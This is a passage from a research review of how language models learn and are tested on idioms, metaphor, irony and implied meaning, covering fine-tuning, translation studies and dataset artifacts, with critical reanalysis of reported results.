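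This is an impressive gain on items that earlier training had barely improved, but it depends on the order of training. When the model trained on the idiom statements before ordinary NLI, it scored 78.1% overall and 33% on the wrong readings, the same as with no idiom statements. Either the NLI training erased what the model had learned, or the gain came from something less durable than knowledge of idioms.

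The model also did about as well on idioms that the statements didn't cover. In IMPLI, it scored 84.7% on covered idioms and 82.4% on uncovered ones, and it scored 77.8% on both in the test of whether a continuation fits a story. Zeng and colleagues see this as generalization. It also means that the definitions themselves contributed little, because otherwise the model should have done much better on the covered idioms. The gain on the story test is large because BART scored only 52.6% without the statements, which probably reflects a training run that went badly. That score is barely better than guessing, even though the model had trained on the task, and the RoBERTa model in *It's not Rocket Science* chose between the same continuations with 82% accuracy after ordinary training.

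The researchers trained no model on an equal number of statements about literal phrases, so we can't tell how much the figurative content mattered. The statements also cover only figurative meanings, which the researchers list as the main limitation. A model that learned to read every idiom figuratively would do well on these tests.

### From poetry to idioms

Attia and colleagues tested whether training on one figure of speech helps with another. They used ALLaM and Fanar, which specialize in Arabic, and the multilingual Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained separate copies of each model on 1,000 poems with explanations, 800 proverbs with explanations, 1,000 items from each of two collections about Arab culture (Palm and ArabCulture), and the control set of Arabic grammar questions. They removed the proverbs from Palm to keep figurative material out of the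 cultural training.

The test has 150 Egyptian idioms, each with a correct and an incorrect explanation, so guessing scores 50%. The four models answered every question three times, which makes $4 \times 3 \times 150 = 1{,}800$ answers. Poetry training turned 100 wrong answers into right ones and 58 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 42 answers:

$$\frac{100 - 58}{1800} = 2.33 \text{ points}$$

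Unlike this gain, the 1.83-point gain from proverb training was not statistically significant. The table shows the change in each model's score, in points. The last column comes from a separate experiment with all 6,984 poems in the collection.

| Model | Score before (%) | 1,000 poems | 800 proverbs | Palm | ArabCulture | 6,984 poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 84.0 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
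| Fanar | 76.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 68.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +3.8 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.6 | +6.9 | +8.2 | +3.8 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| Average | 72.1 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

Llama accounted for 31 of the 42 extra correct answers after poetry training. The other three models together gained 11 correct answers out of 1,350, or 0.8 percentage points. After proverb training, Llama gained 37 correct answers, while the other three together lost 4.

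The two Arabic models had less to gain. Attia and colleagues suggest that they had already learned most of the relevant material in pretraining, and that training on a small, narrow dataset then added noise. ALLaM's results are consistent with this. It started with about five right answers for every wrong one, so roughly random changes to its answers would spoil more than they fixed. Poetry training corrected 13 of its wrong answers and made 18 right ones wrong. Cultural training with Palm caused the clearest losses, lowering ALLaM's score on Arabic proverbs by 3.7 points and Fanar's by 3.0.

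Llama started less than 10 points above guessing, and its answers changed easily. It accounted for 93 of the 158 changes after poetry training, including 31 of the 58 for the worse. Its low score is partly due to its size and to how the test presents the idioms. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the same 150 idioms. The small Llama scored 60.0%, and a version with 70 billion parameters scored 88.7%. Adding a sentence that used the idiom raised the small model's score to 78.7%, a gain more than twice as large as the one from poetry training.

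### Did the figurative content cause the gain?

Attia and colleagues conclude that it did, because idiom scores fell after control training. But the control test seems to have used a larger set of idioms. This matters because, according to the 2025 paper, the full collection of 325 comes from a book published in 1949, and the researchers picked the 150 because they were more familiar.

That paper also has scores on all 325 idioms for three of the four models before any training, with two sets of incorrect explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote both sets. In one, it simply made up a plausible but wrong explanation, and in the other, it changed one element of the correct explanation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

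| Model | Untrained, 150 familiar idioms | Untrained, all 325, made-up explanations | Untrained, all 325, altered explanations | After control training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 85.3 | 78.5 | 84.6 | 79.0 |
| Fanar | 77.3 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

In the training study, ALLaM scored 5.0 points lower after control training than at the start, the largest drop that Attia and colleagues report. But this drop may come entirely from the switch to a harder test, because with the made-up explanations, the untrained ALLaM scores almost 7 points lower on all 325 idioms than on the familiar 150. Control training raised the three models' average by 1.3 points if they were tested with the made-up explanations, but lowered it by 2.7 if they were tested with the altered ones. Without knowing which set was used, we can't say whether control training helped or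 hurt.

The other training sets give mixed evidence on whether figurative content matters. Llama gained more from poems and proverbs than from either cultural collection, as expected if it does. But Qwen gained more from both cultural collections than from 1,000 poems, and got slightly worse after training on proverbs. Training on seven times as many poems raised the average by only a third of a point, or six answers out of 1,800, and left Llama worse than before training. If poetry improves models' understanding of non-literal language, more of it should help, unless the longer training itself did harm.

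The reported uncertainty is also too small for a claim about training in general. The three runs shuffle the answer options but do not repeat the training, so each result comes from a single trained copy of each model. A second copy trained on the same poems might score differently, and the data don't show by how much. The published interval around the 2.33 points reflects only the choice of idioms. The four models' gains are −1.1, 1.6, 2.0 and 6.9 points. If we treat these as a sample of how training on poetry affects models of this kind, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 8 points.

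Even if Llama's gain is real, it may not come from a better understanding of figurative language. Llama tends to favor whichever explanation comes first. In the 2025 paper, it chose the right explanation of a proverb 81.8% of the time when that explanation came first and 66.7% when it came second, while the gap for ALLaM was 4 points. Any training that weakened this bias would raise Llama's score without improving its understanding of idioms. Comparing its scores for each position before and after training would show whether this happened. Practice with explanations, which the control training lacked, could also have helped.

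Attia and colleagues point out that training on poetry raised proverb scores by only 1.0 point ($p = 0.23$), so only the idiom result supports a broader figurative ability. They used only LoRA, tried few settings and tested no larger models. They say that because the tests were small, the results show the limits of what current Arabic datasets can support and do not prove that culture and figurative language are unrelated.

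The test also covers only part of knowing an idiom. When the 22 models in the 2025 paper had to choose which of two idioms fits a sentence, they averaged 64.5%, 14 points below their average for choosing the right explanation. The small Llama scored 54%. The training study didn't include this task, so we don't know whether training on poetry helps a model use idioms.

### Implied meaning more broadly

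Figurative language is one of many ways to mean more than the words say. If someone asks a colleague to hang out after work and she replies, "I could do with a stiff drink", she has accepted without saying yes. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, tested whether training on ordinary NLI teaches models to recognize such implications. They fine-tuned T5-XXL, a large version of T5, on each of four standard NLI datasets. All four versions recognized more than 90% of the conclusions stated openly in the text, but three recognized only 50% to 53% of the implied ones. The fourth, trained on a dataset designed to make models fail, recognized 71%.

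The researchers then built a training set, INLI, with 10,000 short passages and 40,000 conclusions. Half of the passages are conversations with indirect answers, and half describe social situations, such as a food fight in an elegant restaurant. For each passage, Google's Gemini-Pro wrote one conclusion that is implied, one that is stated, one that is neither supported nor ruled out, and one that contradicts the text. After training on INLI, T5-XXL labelled 88.5% of the implied conclusions correctly. Its accuracy on the standard NLI datasets changed by about a point or less, so it remained about as good at ordinary literal inference.

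Havaldar and colleagues also trained on some parts of INLI and tested on others. The social situations come from two sources, NormBank and SocialChem.

| Training material | Tested on the same kind of material (%) | Tested on | Score there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | 91.7 | SocialChem | 79.5 |
| SocialChem | 91.3 | NormBank | 85.0 |
| Conversations | 96.5 | Both sets of situations | 69.5 |
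| Both sets of situations | 91.3 | Conversations | 79.6 |
| NormBank and conversations | 94.5 | SocialChem | 80.4 |
| SocialChem and conversations | 94.2 | NormBank | 85.1 |

Guessing would score about 25%, so a good deal carries over, but accuracy always drops, by 6 to 27 points. Some of what carries over may be the writing style of Gemini-Pro, which wrote the conclusions in every part of the dataset. The researchers don't give scores for the same model before training on each part, which we would need to calculate the gain.

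The last two rows are the most informative about whether training builds a general skill. Adding 20,000 conversation examples to the training material raised the SocialChem score from 79.5% to 80.4% and the NormBank score from 85.0% to 85.1%. If practice with one kind of implied meaning improved understanding of implied meaning in general, the conversations should have raised these scores more.

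## What has training models to translate idioms achieved?

The French sentence "Vous devez avoir la dalle" means "You must be starving". At the end of 2022, the translation service DeepL rendered it as "You must have the slab", one of many such mistakes by commercial systems that Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig (2023) collected in *Crossing the Threshold*. Translation is a useful test of idiom understanding because a word-for-word rendering shows that the model took the phrase literally, and there are no answer options to guess from.

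Training has made models translate idioms less literally, and in one study it did so without worsening translations of the same phrases used literally. The largest recent gain, about 14 points from reinforcement learning, is harder to interpret and may have little to do with idioms.

### Counting literal mistakes

Standard scores such as BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, cover the whole sentence, so a mistake on two or three words barely changes them. Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler (2022), in *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore introduced LitTER, short for "literal translation error rate". It needs a sentence with the idiom marked, a human reference translation and a bilingual dictionary, and it works in four steps:

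1. Take the words of the marked idiom, such as "kick the bucket".
2. List the dictionary translations of each word. For French, the list for "bucket" might contain "seau" and "baquet".
3. Drop a word's whole list if the reference contains anything on it. If the sentence is about an actual bucket and the reference has "seau", a model that writes "baquet" has made no mistake.
4. Count a literal error if the model's translation contains any word on the remaining lists.

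Some idioms are much more common than others, so Baziotis and colleagues average the results for each idiom first and then average across idioms:

$$E = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{j \in L} \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{(s,t) \in P_j} M(\hat{t}_s, t)$$

$L$ is the set of idioms, $P_j$ is the set of test sentences that contain idiom $j$, $t$ is the reference translation of a sentence $s$, and $\hat{t}_s$ is the model's translation of it. For LitTER, $M$ is 1 if there is a literal error and 0 otherwise.

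LitTER wrongly counts an error if a listed word translates some other part of the sentence, and Baziotis and colleagues had trouble with German compound words. A model can also get a perfect score by leaving the idiom out or inventing something unrelated. Because of step 3, LitTER can't catch literal phrases translated as if they were idioms, such as writing that a man died when he only kicked a bucket. Baziotis and colleagues recommend using it together with other measures. One of theirs finds the words that translate the idiom in the reference and in the model's output, and calculates how many of the reference's words the model used.

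### Adding idioms to the training data

Baziotis and colleagues searched about two million English–French sentence pairs, from the European Parliament and TED talks, for 225 English idioms. They put half of each idiom's sentences into a training set (1,327 pairs) and kept the other half for testing (1,383 pairs). They then trained models on the ordinary sentences alone, on the ordinary sentences plus the idiom set, and on the same mixture with the idiom set repeated 20 times. Some models were trained from scratch, and others started from mBART, a model pretrained on text in many languages but not on translations.

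| Training data | Starting point | Literal errors (%) | Idiom words matching the reference (%) | BLEU, news | BLEU, idiom sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | Scratch | 56.3 | 26.8 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Ordinary only | mBART | 48.4 | 29.1 | 38.6 | 36.5 |
| Plus idioms | Scratch | 44.8 | 31.7 | 34.8 | 35.3 |
| Plus idioms | mBART | 40.8 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Plus idioms, 20 times | Scratch | 37.1 | 32.3 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
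| Plus idioms, 20 times | mBART | 28.9 | 32.9 | 38.7 | 36.0 |

Idiom sentences made up only about 0.06% of the training data, but adding them cut literal translation errors by 8 to 12 points and raised accuracy on the idiom words by 4 to 5 points. BLEU on news text hardly changed. However, the models had trained on every test idiom in other sentences, so this is a gain in vocabulary rather than in the ability to interpret unfamiliar idioms. Each result comes from a single training run.

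A drop in literal errors is not enough to show that a model understands idioms better. Repeating the idiom set 20 times cut mBART's literal errors by another 12 points without making its idiom translations any more accurate. The model mostly learned to avoid the literal words. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the English words with random ones during mBART's training, without adding any idiom sentences, literal errors fell from 48% to 37%, but accuracy on the idiom words also fell, from 29% to 26%. They suspect that the model had learned to rely less on the English sentence and was making up more of its translations.

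Pretraining also changed how the models used context. The researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the idiom with one calculated from the idiom's words in isolation. This made the mBART models' translations clearly worse but hardly affected those of the models trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch had apparently been making little use of the surrounding sentence when translating the idiom.

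### Giving idioms more weight

Liu and colleagues first studied the problem in an invented language with ten symbols, 0 to 9. The model translates a symbol by adding ten, so "3 5" becomes "13 15", except that "0 1" becomes "12" instead of "10 11". This exception stands in for an idiom. A small model went from always getting it wrong to always getting it right once roughly 10% of the training sentences contained it. Larger models had a less distinct threshold, and all the models needed fewer examples when a special symbol marked the exception in advance. Surprisingly, bigger models and models trained on more data did worse on the exception.

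No real idiom appears in close to 10% of sentences, and Baziotis and colleagues got clear effects from far less. The invented language's rules are perfectly regular, which probably makes a model less likely to learn an exception. The experiment still helps explain why models translate rare idioms literally, and Liu and colleagues also found that commercial systems translated common idioms better than rare ones.

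They then tried two remedies on a translation model with 360 million parameters, which they trained on film subtitles to translate French, Finnish and Japanese into English. The first gives sentences that contain a listed idiom more weight in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \alpha^{\mathbb{1}(x_i \in A)}\, \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the usual loss on sentence $x_i$, $A$ is the set of sentences that match the list, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight. The matching doesn't check how a sentence uses the phrase, so literal uses get the extra weight too.

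The second remedy is retrieval. Each time the model is about to choose a word, the system searches the training data for the moments at which the model's internal state was most similar and notes which word came next there. It mixes these words with the model's own prediction:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{retrieved}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

The researchers scored each translation 0 if it contained a severe error of meaning, 0.5 for a major one and 1 otherwise. These are the average scores, in percent:

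| Test sentences | Original model | Retrieval | Extra weight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, idiomatic | 61.8 | 66.6 | 70.1 | 74.6 |
| French, same phrases used literally | 70.4 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| French, ordinary TED sentences | 75.3 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 82.3 |
| Finnish, idiomatic | 48.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| Finnish, same phrases used literally | 76.9 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| Finnish, ordinary TED sentences | 76.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 82.8 |
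| Japanese, idiomatic | 41.5 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Japanese, same phrases used literally | 64.8 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Japanese, ordinary TED sentences | 62.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

Using both methods raised the idiom score by about 13 points in French, 14 in Finnish and 4 in Japanese, where the model had far less training data. Extra weight alone added 8 points in both French and Finnish, and the model didn't get worse at translating literal uses. This is better evidence than most studies of idiom classification and matching offer, because it covers two of the four literal comparisons: the same phrases used literally, and ordinary text. But the French and Finnish tests have only about 80 literal sentences each, so 4 points there is about three sentences. The researchers also did the scoring themselves, and the training data contained the same idioms as the tests.

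Giving more weight to idioms did little for translation in general. On ordinary French sentences, it lowered the score slightly, while retrieval alone raised the score by almost 9 points. Many of the improvements involved names. For example, the original model translated a sentence about open-heart surgery in Nigeria as one about surgery "in Forbes", and the model with both methods got it right.

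### Rewarding good translations

Chatbots still mistranslated idioms in 2025. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), native Chinese speakers checked nine systems' English translations of idioms in 100 passages. The best system, GPT-4, made mistakes in 28% of cases. It got more than 80% right in news text but only about half in general web text, though each figure comes from just 25 passages.

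In *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, Agarwal, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5 (3B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), to translate idioms. They used 1,623 Chinese idioms with English translations and trained on 1,000 of them. They also put together 1,000 Hindi pairs, some from film subtitles and some written by GPT-5, and trained on 800. Training compared the scores of four translations of each idiom.

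The scores come from quality-estimation models, which learned from human ratings to judge translations. One of them, CometKiwi, sees only the original and the translation. The other, COMET, also sees a reference. Agarwal and colleagues built four rewards from them, writing $y$ for the model's translation and $Q$ for a score:

| Reward | Formula | What it encourages | Gain over the untrained model (points) |
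|---|---|---|---|
| QE-Positive | $Q(\text{idiom}, y)$ | Closeness to the original idiom | 13.2 |
| QE-Negative | $-Q(\text{literal}, y)$ | Distance from a word-for-word English version | 13.2 |
| QE-Constrained | $Q(\text{idiom}, y) - Q(\text{literal}, y)$ | Both | 13.6 |
| QE-DA | $Q(\text{idiom}, y, \text{reference})$ | Closeness to the correct translation | 14.6 |

The average gain was 13.7 points. On 400 ordinary sentence pairs, the same models scored 8.4 points higher than the untrained ones but 7.9 points lower than the best dedicated translation system.

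Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the correct translations, lowered scores by 5.6 points on idioms and almost 17 points on ordinary text, compared with the untrained models. Agarwal and colleagues think that copying teaches the model particular sentences instead of meanings. A simpler explanation for the drop on ordinary text is that a model trained for three rounds on about a thousand short phrases learns to answer with short phrases.

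### What the 14 points measure

The gain is in the average of five scores, each on a scale of up to 100: CometKiwi, COMET, word overlap with the reference (ROUGE), similarity in meaning to the reference, measured by an embedding model, and a rating from another language model. The CometKiwi and COMET models also supplied the training rewards. Reinforcement learning is good at raising whatever it rewards, so these two scores would probably go up even if the translations got no better. They are unlikely to account for the whole gain, because if the other three scores hadn't changed, both would have had to rise by about 34 points, from the low 40s to the high 70s. But the average of the other three would be a fairer measure.

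The test items are idioms without surrounding sentences, and the researchers removed Hindi pairs whose translations were too literal. Unlike the test by Liu and colleagues, this one includes no literal uses, so it can't show whether a model always avoids the literal reading.

It is also odd that the four rewards gave near-identical results, because QE-Negative contains no information about what the idiom means. It rewards any text that differs from the word-for-word version, including text about something else entirely, yet it worked as well as QE-Positive. Agarwal and colleagues take the near-identical results as a sign that the method is robust. But either the models already knew many of the meanings and only needed to learn not to translate literally, or the training taught them something useful that isn't specific to idioms.

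The results for transfer between languages point to the second explanation. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this gain, with about 6 points in the abstract, 8.62 in the discussion of the results, 5.73 in the conclusion and a fourth figure in the detailed comparisons.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Gain over untrained model | Difference from model trained on the test language |
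|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Hindi | Qwen | 8.04 | 0.38 |
| Chinese | Hindi | Llama | 15.73 | 1.81 |
| Hindi | Chinese | Qwen | 7.73 | −1.31 |
| Hindi | Chinese | Llama | 12.70 | 0.76 |

The four gains over the untrained models average 11.05, while all eight numbers average exactly 5.73. So the conclusion seems to mix two comparisons, and the transfer gain is probably larger than the abstract suggests.

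A model trained on Hindi idioms did about as well on Chinese idioms as a model trained on Chinese ones, even though Hindi idioms can't teach a model what Chinese ones mean. This casts doubt on the idea that the models learned about idioms. What they learned mostly doesn't depend on the language, and it helps with ordinary sentences too.

One possible explanation is that the models learned the output format. Both are base models, which continue a text and have had no training in following instructions. Such a model may add commentary, repeat itself or keep writing after the translation, which would lower all five scores. Their starting scores were very low, with the judge giving them between 1.5 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Learning to write one clean English translation and stop would raise the scores on Chinese idioms, Hindi idioms and ordinary text under any of the four rewards. Agarwal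 and colleagues didn't train the same models with the same rewards on ordinary sentences, a control that would show how much of the gain depends on idioms.

### Do the reward models recognize a good idiom translation?

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their models can only be as good as the models that score them. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested that kind of scoring model in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*. They wrote English sentences that contain an idiom and gave each a literal and an idiomatic translation, across nine languages. The literal Spanish translation of "That name doesn't ring a bell" is about a name that doesn't touch a bell, so a good scorer should rate the idiomatic one higher. They divided each scorer's average score for the literal translations by its average for the idiomatic ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the scorer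 rates literal translations higher on average.

Of the 21 systems they tested, only three preferred the idiomatic translations in all nine languages: the two larger versions of Google's MetricX-24 and Gemma 4 (31B), a general language model that they prompted to give a score. The CometKiwi version that Agarwal and colleagues used as a reward preferred the literal translations in every language, with ratios from 1.07 in Chinese to 1.45 in Greek. When the researchers mixed literal and idiomatic sentences in different proportions, this version's ranking of the Chinese mixtures was close to random.

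This result doesn't transfer directly to the reinforcement-learning study. Marmonier and colleagues translated full sentences, and from English rather than into it. They included no Hindi, had only 15 original sentences for Chinese, and didn't test COMET, which uses a reference translation. Still, a reward that scores literal translations slightly higher than idiomatic ones, or about the same, is unlikely to teach a model to translate idiomatically. QE-Positive worked anyway, which is one more reason to think the gain came from something else.

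Yang and colleagues studied translation from Chinese into English. They compared the scores of several automatic measures with human ratings of the idiom's translation on its own, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues scored. The correlation was moderate for COMET (0.47) and practically zero for CometKiwi (0.03). They used a larger version of CometKiwi than the one that supplied the rewards. It still scored a correct translation higher than a deliberately literal one 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

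Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 450 rated translations to tell good idiom translations from bad ones. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for CometKiwi. However, *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) reports that language models used as judges score non-literal translations inconsistently and may not know expressions that became popular after their training.

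### Looking the idiom up instead

If a model doesn't know what an idiom means, a system can look up the meaning during translation, with no training on figurative language. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, compared lookup with training on Qwen2.5 (7B), using a collection of short idiom explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the translations of the idioms on a three-level scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to a score where higher is better.

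| System | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct translation | 0.668 | 0.689 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.658 | 0.708 |
| Untrained, with every idiom looked up | 0.644 | 0.700 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no lookup | 0.637 | 0.814 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with lookup | 0.643 | 0.829 |

Looking up every idiom made little difference to the untrained model and slightly worsened its translations into English. This is surprising, because supplying the definition fixed most of the errors that open models made on MIDI's multiple-choice questions. But writing a natural translation is a different skill from recognizing the right meaning, and a small model may follow the wording of the explanation too closely. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about 3 points out of 100 for translation into English but raised it by 12 or more for translation into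 Chinese, so the failure of fine-tuning in the study by Agarwal and colleagues isn't general.

Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to look something up. Half of the reward was a COMET score and half was Claude's rating of the idiom on a five-level scale, so the test again resembles the reward. From Chinese to English, the trained model scored 0.728 and looked something up for 31% of the sentences. A version that had learned never to look anything up scored 0.693, and one that always did scored 0.686. Reinforcement learning without lookups added only 2.5 points out of 100, much less than the 14 points in the study of bare idioms, though the scales aren't directly comparable.

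Neither approach adds much to a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.758 on the five-level scale when it translated from Chinese into English by itself. It scored 0.763 when a trained Qwen model selected what to look up, and the Qwen model triggered a lookup for fewer than 2% of the sentences.

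## How much of a high score can surface cues explain?

Surface cues, such as word overlap or the wording of the answers, can explain most of the score on some tests of figurative language and very little on others. On several collections of metaphors, a model that never saw the metaphorical word scored within five points of one that did. But a large chatbot answered 90% correctly on sentence pairs that share few words and were not written to test metaphor.

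Cues matter most in training studies, because a model can learn a dataset's quirks from the part it trains on.

### How a cue gets into a dataset

Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, built a metaphor test, later known as Figurative-NLI, from 150 literal sentences. Two expert annotators replaced the verb in each with a metaphorical one, so "The tax cut will help the economy" became "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". The metaphorical sentence implies the literal one, and they differ by one word. If pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second share fewer words, a model can score well by counting shared words.

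The researchers avoided this by making the other half of the pairs in the same way, but with the literal verb's antonym. In one such pair, an avalanche pulverizes everything in its way in the first sentence and protects it in the second. Overlap is then about the same for both answers, but the clash between the two verbs becomes a cue. A model can detect that "pulverize" sounds destructive and "protect" doesn't without working out any metaphor. RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary NLI, scored 88.1% on the 613 pairs. It did worse on unconventional metaphors, such as a night sky "flurried" with a bombardment. Stowe and colleagues also found that antonyms made wrong readings of idioms much easier to reject.

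The irony items in the same study have more serious problems. Each pairs an ironic message with a statement of what the writer meant. In the vast majority of pairs, the statement contains an antonym of a word in the message ("flattering" and "disgusting") or a negation ("is great" and "is not great"). The label is "doesn't follow" for all 4,762 pairs in one set and 1,867 of the 2,000 in the other, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100% and 93.4%. RoBERTa scored 94.8% and 93.4%.

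The labels also reward taking the message literally. One person writes "Gotta read 70ish+ pages today" and adds the hashtag "#great". The second sentence states that this is bad, which is what the writer means, so it follows from the message. But the pair is labeled as if it doesn't follow, and the paper lists RoBERTa's answer of "follows" as a mistake.

*FLUTE* labels sarcasm in a similar way, which may explain why sarcasm was the only category in which FLUTE training clearly improved the model's labels. About 67% of its sarcasm items are contradictions, so always answering "contradicts" would beat the model with literal training, which scored 61%. The situations are all unpleasant, so the sarcastic sentences tend to sound cheerful ("It's so pleasant to have to hear my next door neighbors argue") and the sincere ones don't. A model could have learned to label cheerful sentences as contradictions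 without learning anything about sarcasm.

### Hiding part of the question

Researchers can look for cues by hiding part of each item and testing how well a model does with the rest. The usual method is an answer-only baseline, a model trained and tested on the answers without the questions. For NLI, the model gets only the second sentence. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested this on ten datasets, and on most of them the model did better than always giving the most common answer. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so the extra points come from patterns in the wording or from general knowledge about which statements tend to be true. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes the same problem in fact-checking, where models given only the claim stay competitive with models also given the evidence.

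Fig-QA's paired design blocks this shortcut, because a model that ignores the metaphor gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%. The items in *It's not Rocket Science* aren't paired this way, and a model that saw only the continuations scored 65% on idioms. That score shows how well a model could do using only the cue, but the full model may have reached the same answers by reading the story.

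In *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) fine-tuned three copies of BERT on each dataset to detect metaphors or idioms. The first copy was given the whole sentence with the expression marked, such as "dark" in "The latest developments move us closer to a dark age". The second was given only the expression, and the third was given the sentence with the expression blanked out. The table gives macro F1 in percent on expressions that were not in the training data. Guessing would score roughly 50.

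| Dataset | Whole sentence | Expression only | Expression hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD_N, noun metaphors written for psychology experiments | 89.6 | 49.1 | 86.7 |
| TroFi, newspaper sentences with 50 chosen verbs | 81.2 | 55.8 | 77.3 |
| MOH, verbs in sentences from the dictionary database WordNet | 63.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| PIE, idioms | 87.1 | 87.5 | 74.5 |
| MAGPIE, idioms | 87.7 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
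| VU Amsterdam, earlier sample | 74.0 | 74.4 | 58.6 |
| VU Amsterdam, Boisson and colleagues' sample | 82.0 | 64.5 | 72.4 |

The psychologists who wrote the CARD_N sentences used each noun once literally and once metaphorically, so the noun alone doesn't predict the label. But the rest of the sentence predicts it almost as well as the whole sentence does. In the idiom collections, the phrase itself is a stronger cue. BERT hadn't seen these idioms in training, so it couldn't have memorized their labels. It may have learned what literal uses look like, since most of those in MAGPIE change the form of the phrase.

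The study also helps to explain why one training example of each use raised scores on the English noun compounds collected by Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues. Boisson and colleagues found that these examples raised the score from 81.5 to 88.2 for the model given the whole sentence, and from 77.6 to 86.2 for the model given only the compound. Because the second model gained slightly more without any context, the examples seem mainly to have taught BERT which compounds are usually idioms.

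Boisson and colleagues conclude that the problem mostly disappears when researchers sample carefully from ordinary text. Their sample of the VU Amsterdam corpus supports this, because the best model with partial information scored about 10 points below the one with full information. But in an earlier sample of the same corpus, models did as well with the word alone as with the whole sentence, so using natural text isn't enough. The main difference seems to be that Boisson and colleagues drew their literal examples, where possible, from words that also appear as metaphors in the corpus.

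Even in their sample, BERT scored 72 with the word hidden, about 70% of the way from guessing to the full result. Some of that may be legitimate, because people can often tell from the words around a gap that a metaphor belongs there. The researchers suggest giving people the same test but didn't do so, and they tried only BERT. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) still includes TroFi among its five test sets.

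### Paraphrasing the metaphor away

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested whether much newer models depend on surface features too. They took the metaphor items from Figurative-NLI, IMPLI, FLUTE and Fig-QA, where one sentence in a pair is usually a rewording of the other. They added Meta4XNLI, a set of ordinary NLI pairs in which annotators later marked the metaphors already there. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, plus Mistral (7B), with no extra training on the task.

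Another model, Cohere's Command R+, used literal words to rewrite every sentence that contained a metaphor. The seven models then answered the same questions about the originals and the rewrites. On average, all seven did worse on the rewrites, which should have been easier if metaphors were the hard part.

The researchers measured overlap as edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. A low number means the sentences are nearly identical. These are the results for Qwen2.5 (72B), the best model. The last two columns give the distance divided by the average sentence length.

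| Dataset | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, rewritten (%) | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, rewritten | Distance per word, original | Distance per word, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43 | 88.58 | 6.07 | 24.22 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| IMPLI | 95.04 | 87.57 | 12.37 | 35.21 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| FLUTE | 87.50 | 86.69 | 23.60 | 37.20 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Fig-QA | 85.24 | 80.57 | 27.31 | 36.32 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
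| Meta4XNLI | 90.47 | 88.63 | 101.44 | 108.42 | 6.3 | 6.5 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. They attribute any apparent ability to understand metaphor to surface features, examples in the prompt and general linguistic knowledge.

The first four rows fit the overlap explanation well. Qwen scored about 95% on the two datasets with the most similar sentences and less on the others. Raw edit distance isn't comparable across datasets, because longer sentences have more characters to change, but the pattern holds after adjusting for length. Meta4XNLI doesn't fit. It has by far the least overlap and the longest sentences, yet Qwen still got 90.47% right. The models may have seen some of its items in pretraining, since XNLI, one of its sources, dates from 2018, but a preference for similar sentences can't explain the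 score.

The rewrites have problems of their own. Nobody corrected them before the test, and the researchers' error analysis shows two ways in which they went wrong:

- Some changed the right answer. Command R+ turned "She was Chanel's muse" into a statement that she worked as a model for Chanel. Qwen then correctly judged that being a model doesn't imply being a muse, and this counted as an error.
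- Some still contained a metaphor. "Her mind is a steel trap" became a sentence about a "very sharp" mind.

The paper counts 375 answers, across the five datasets, that were right for the original and wrong for the rewrite, but not how many of them had these causes. Working backwards from the accuracy scores, many answers also changed the other way:

| Dataset | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
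| Figurative-NLI | 57 | 15 |
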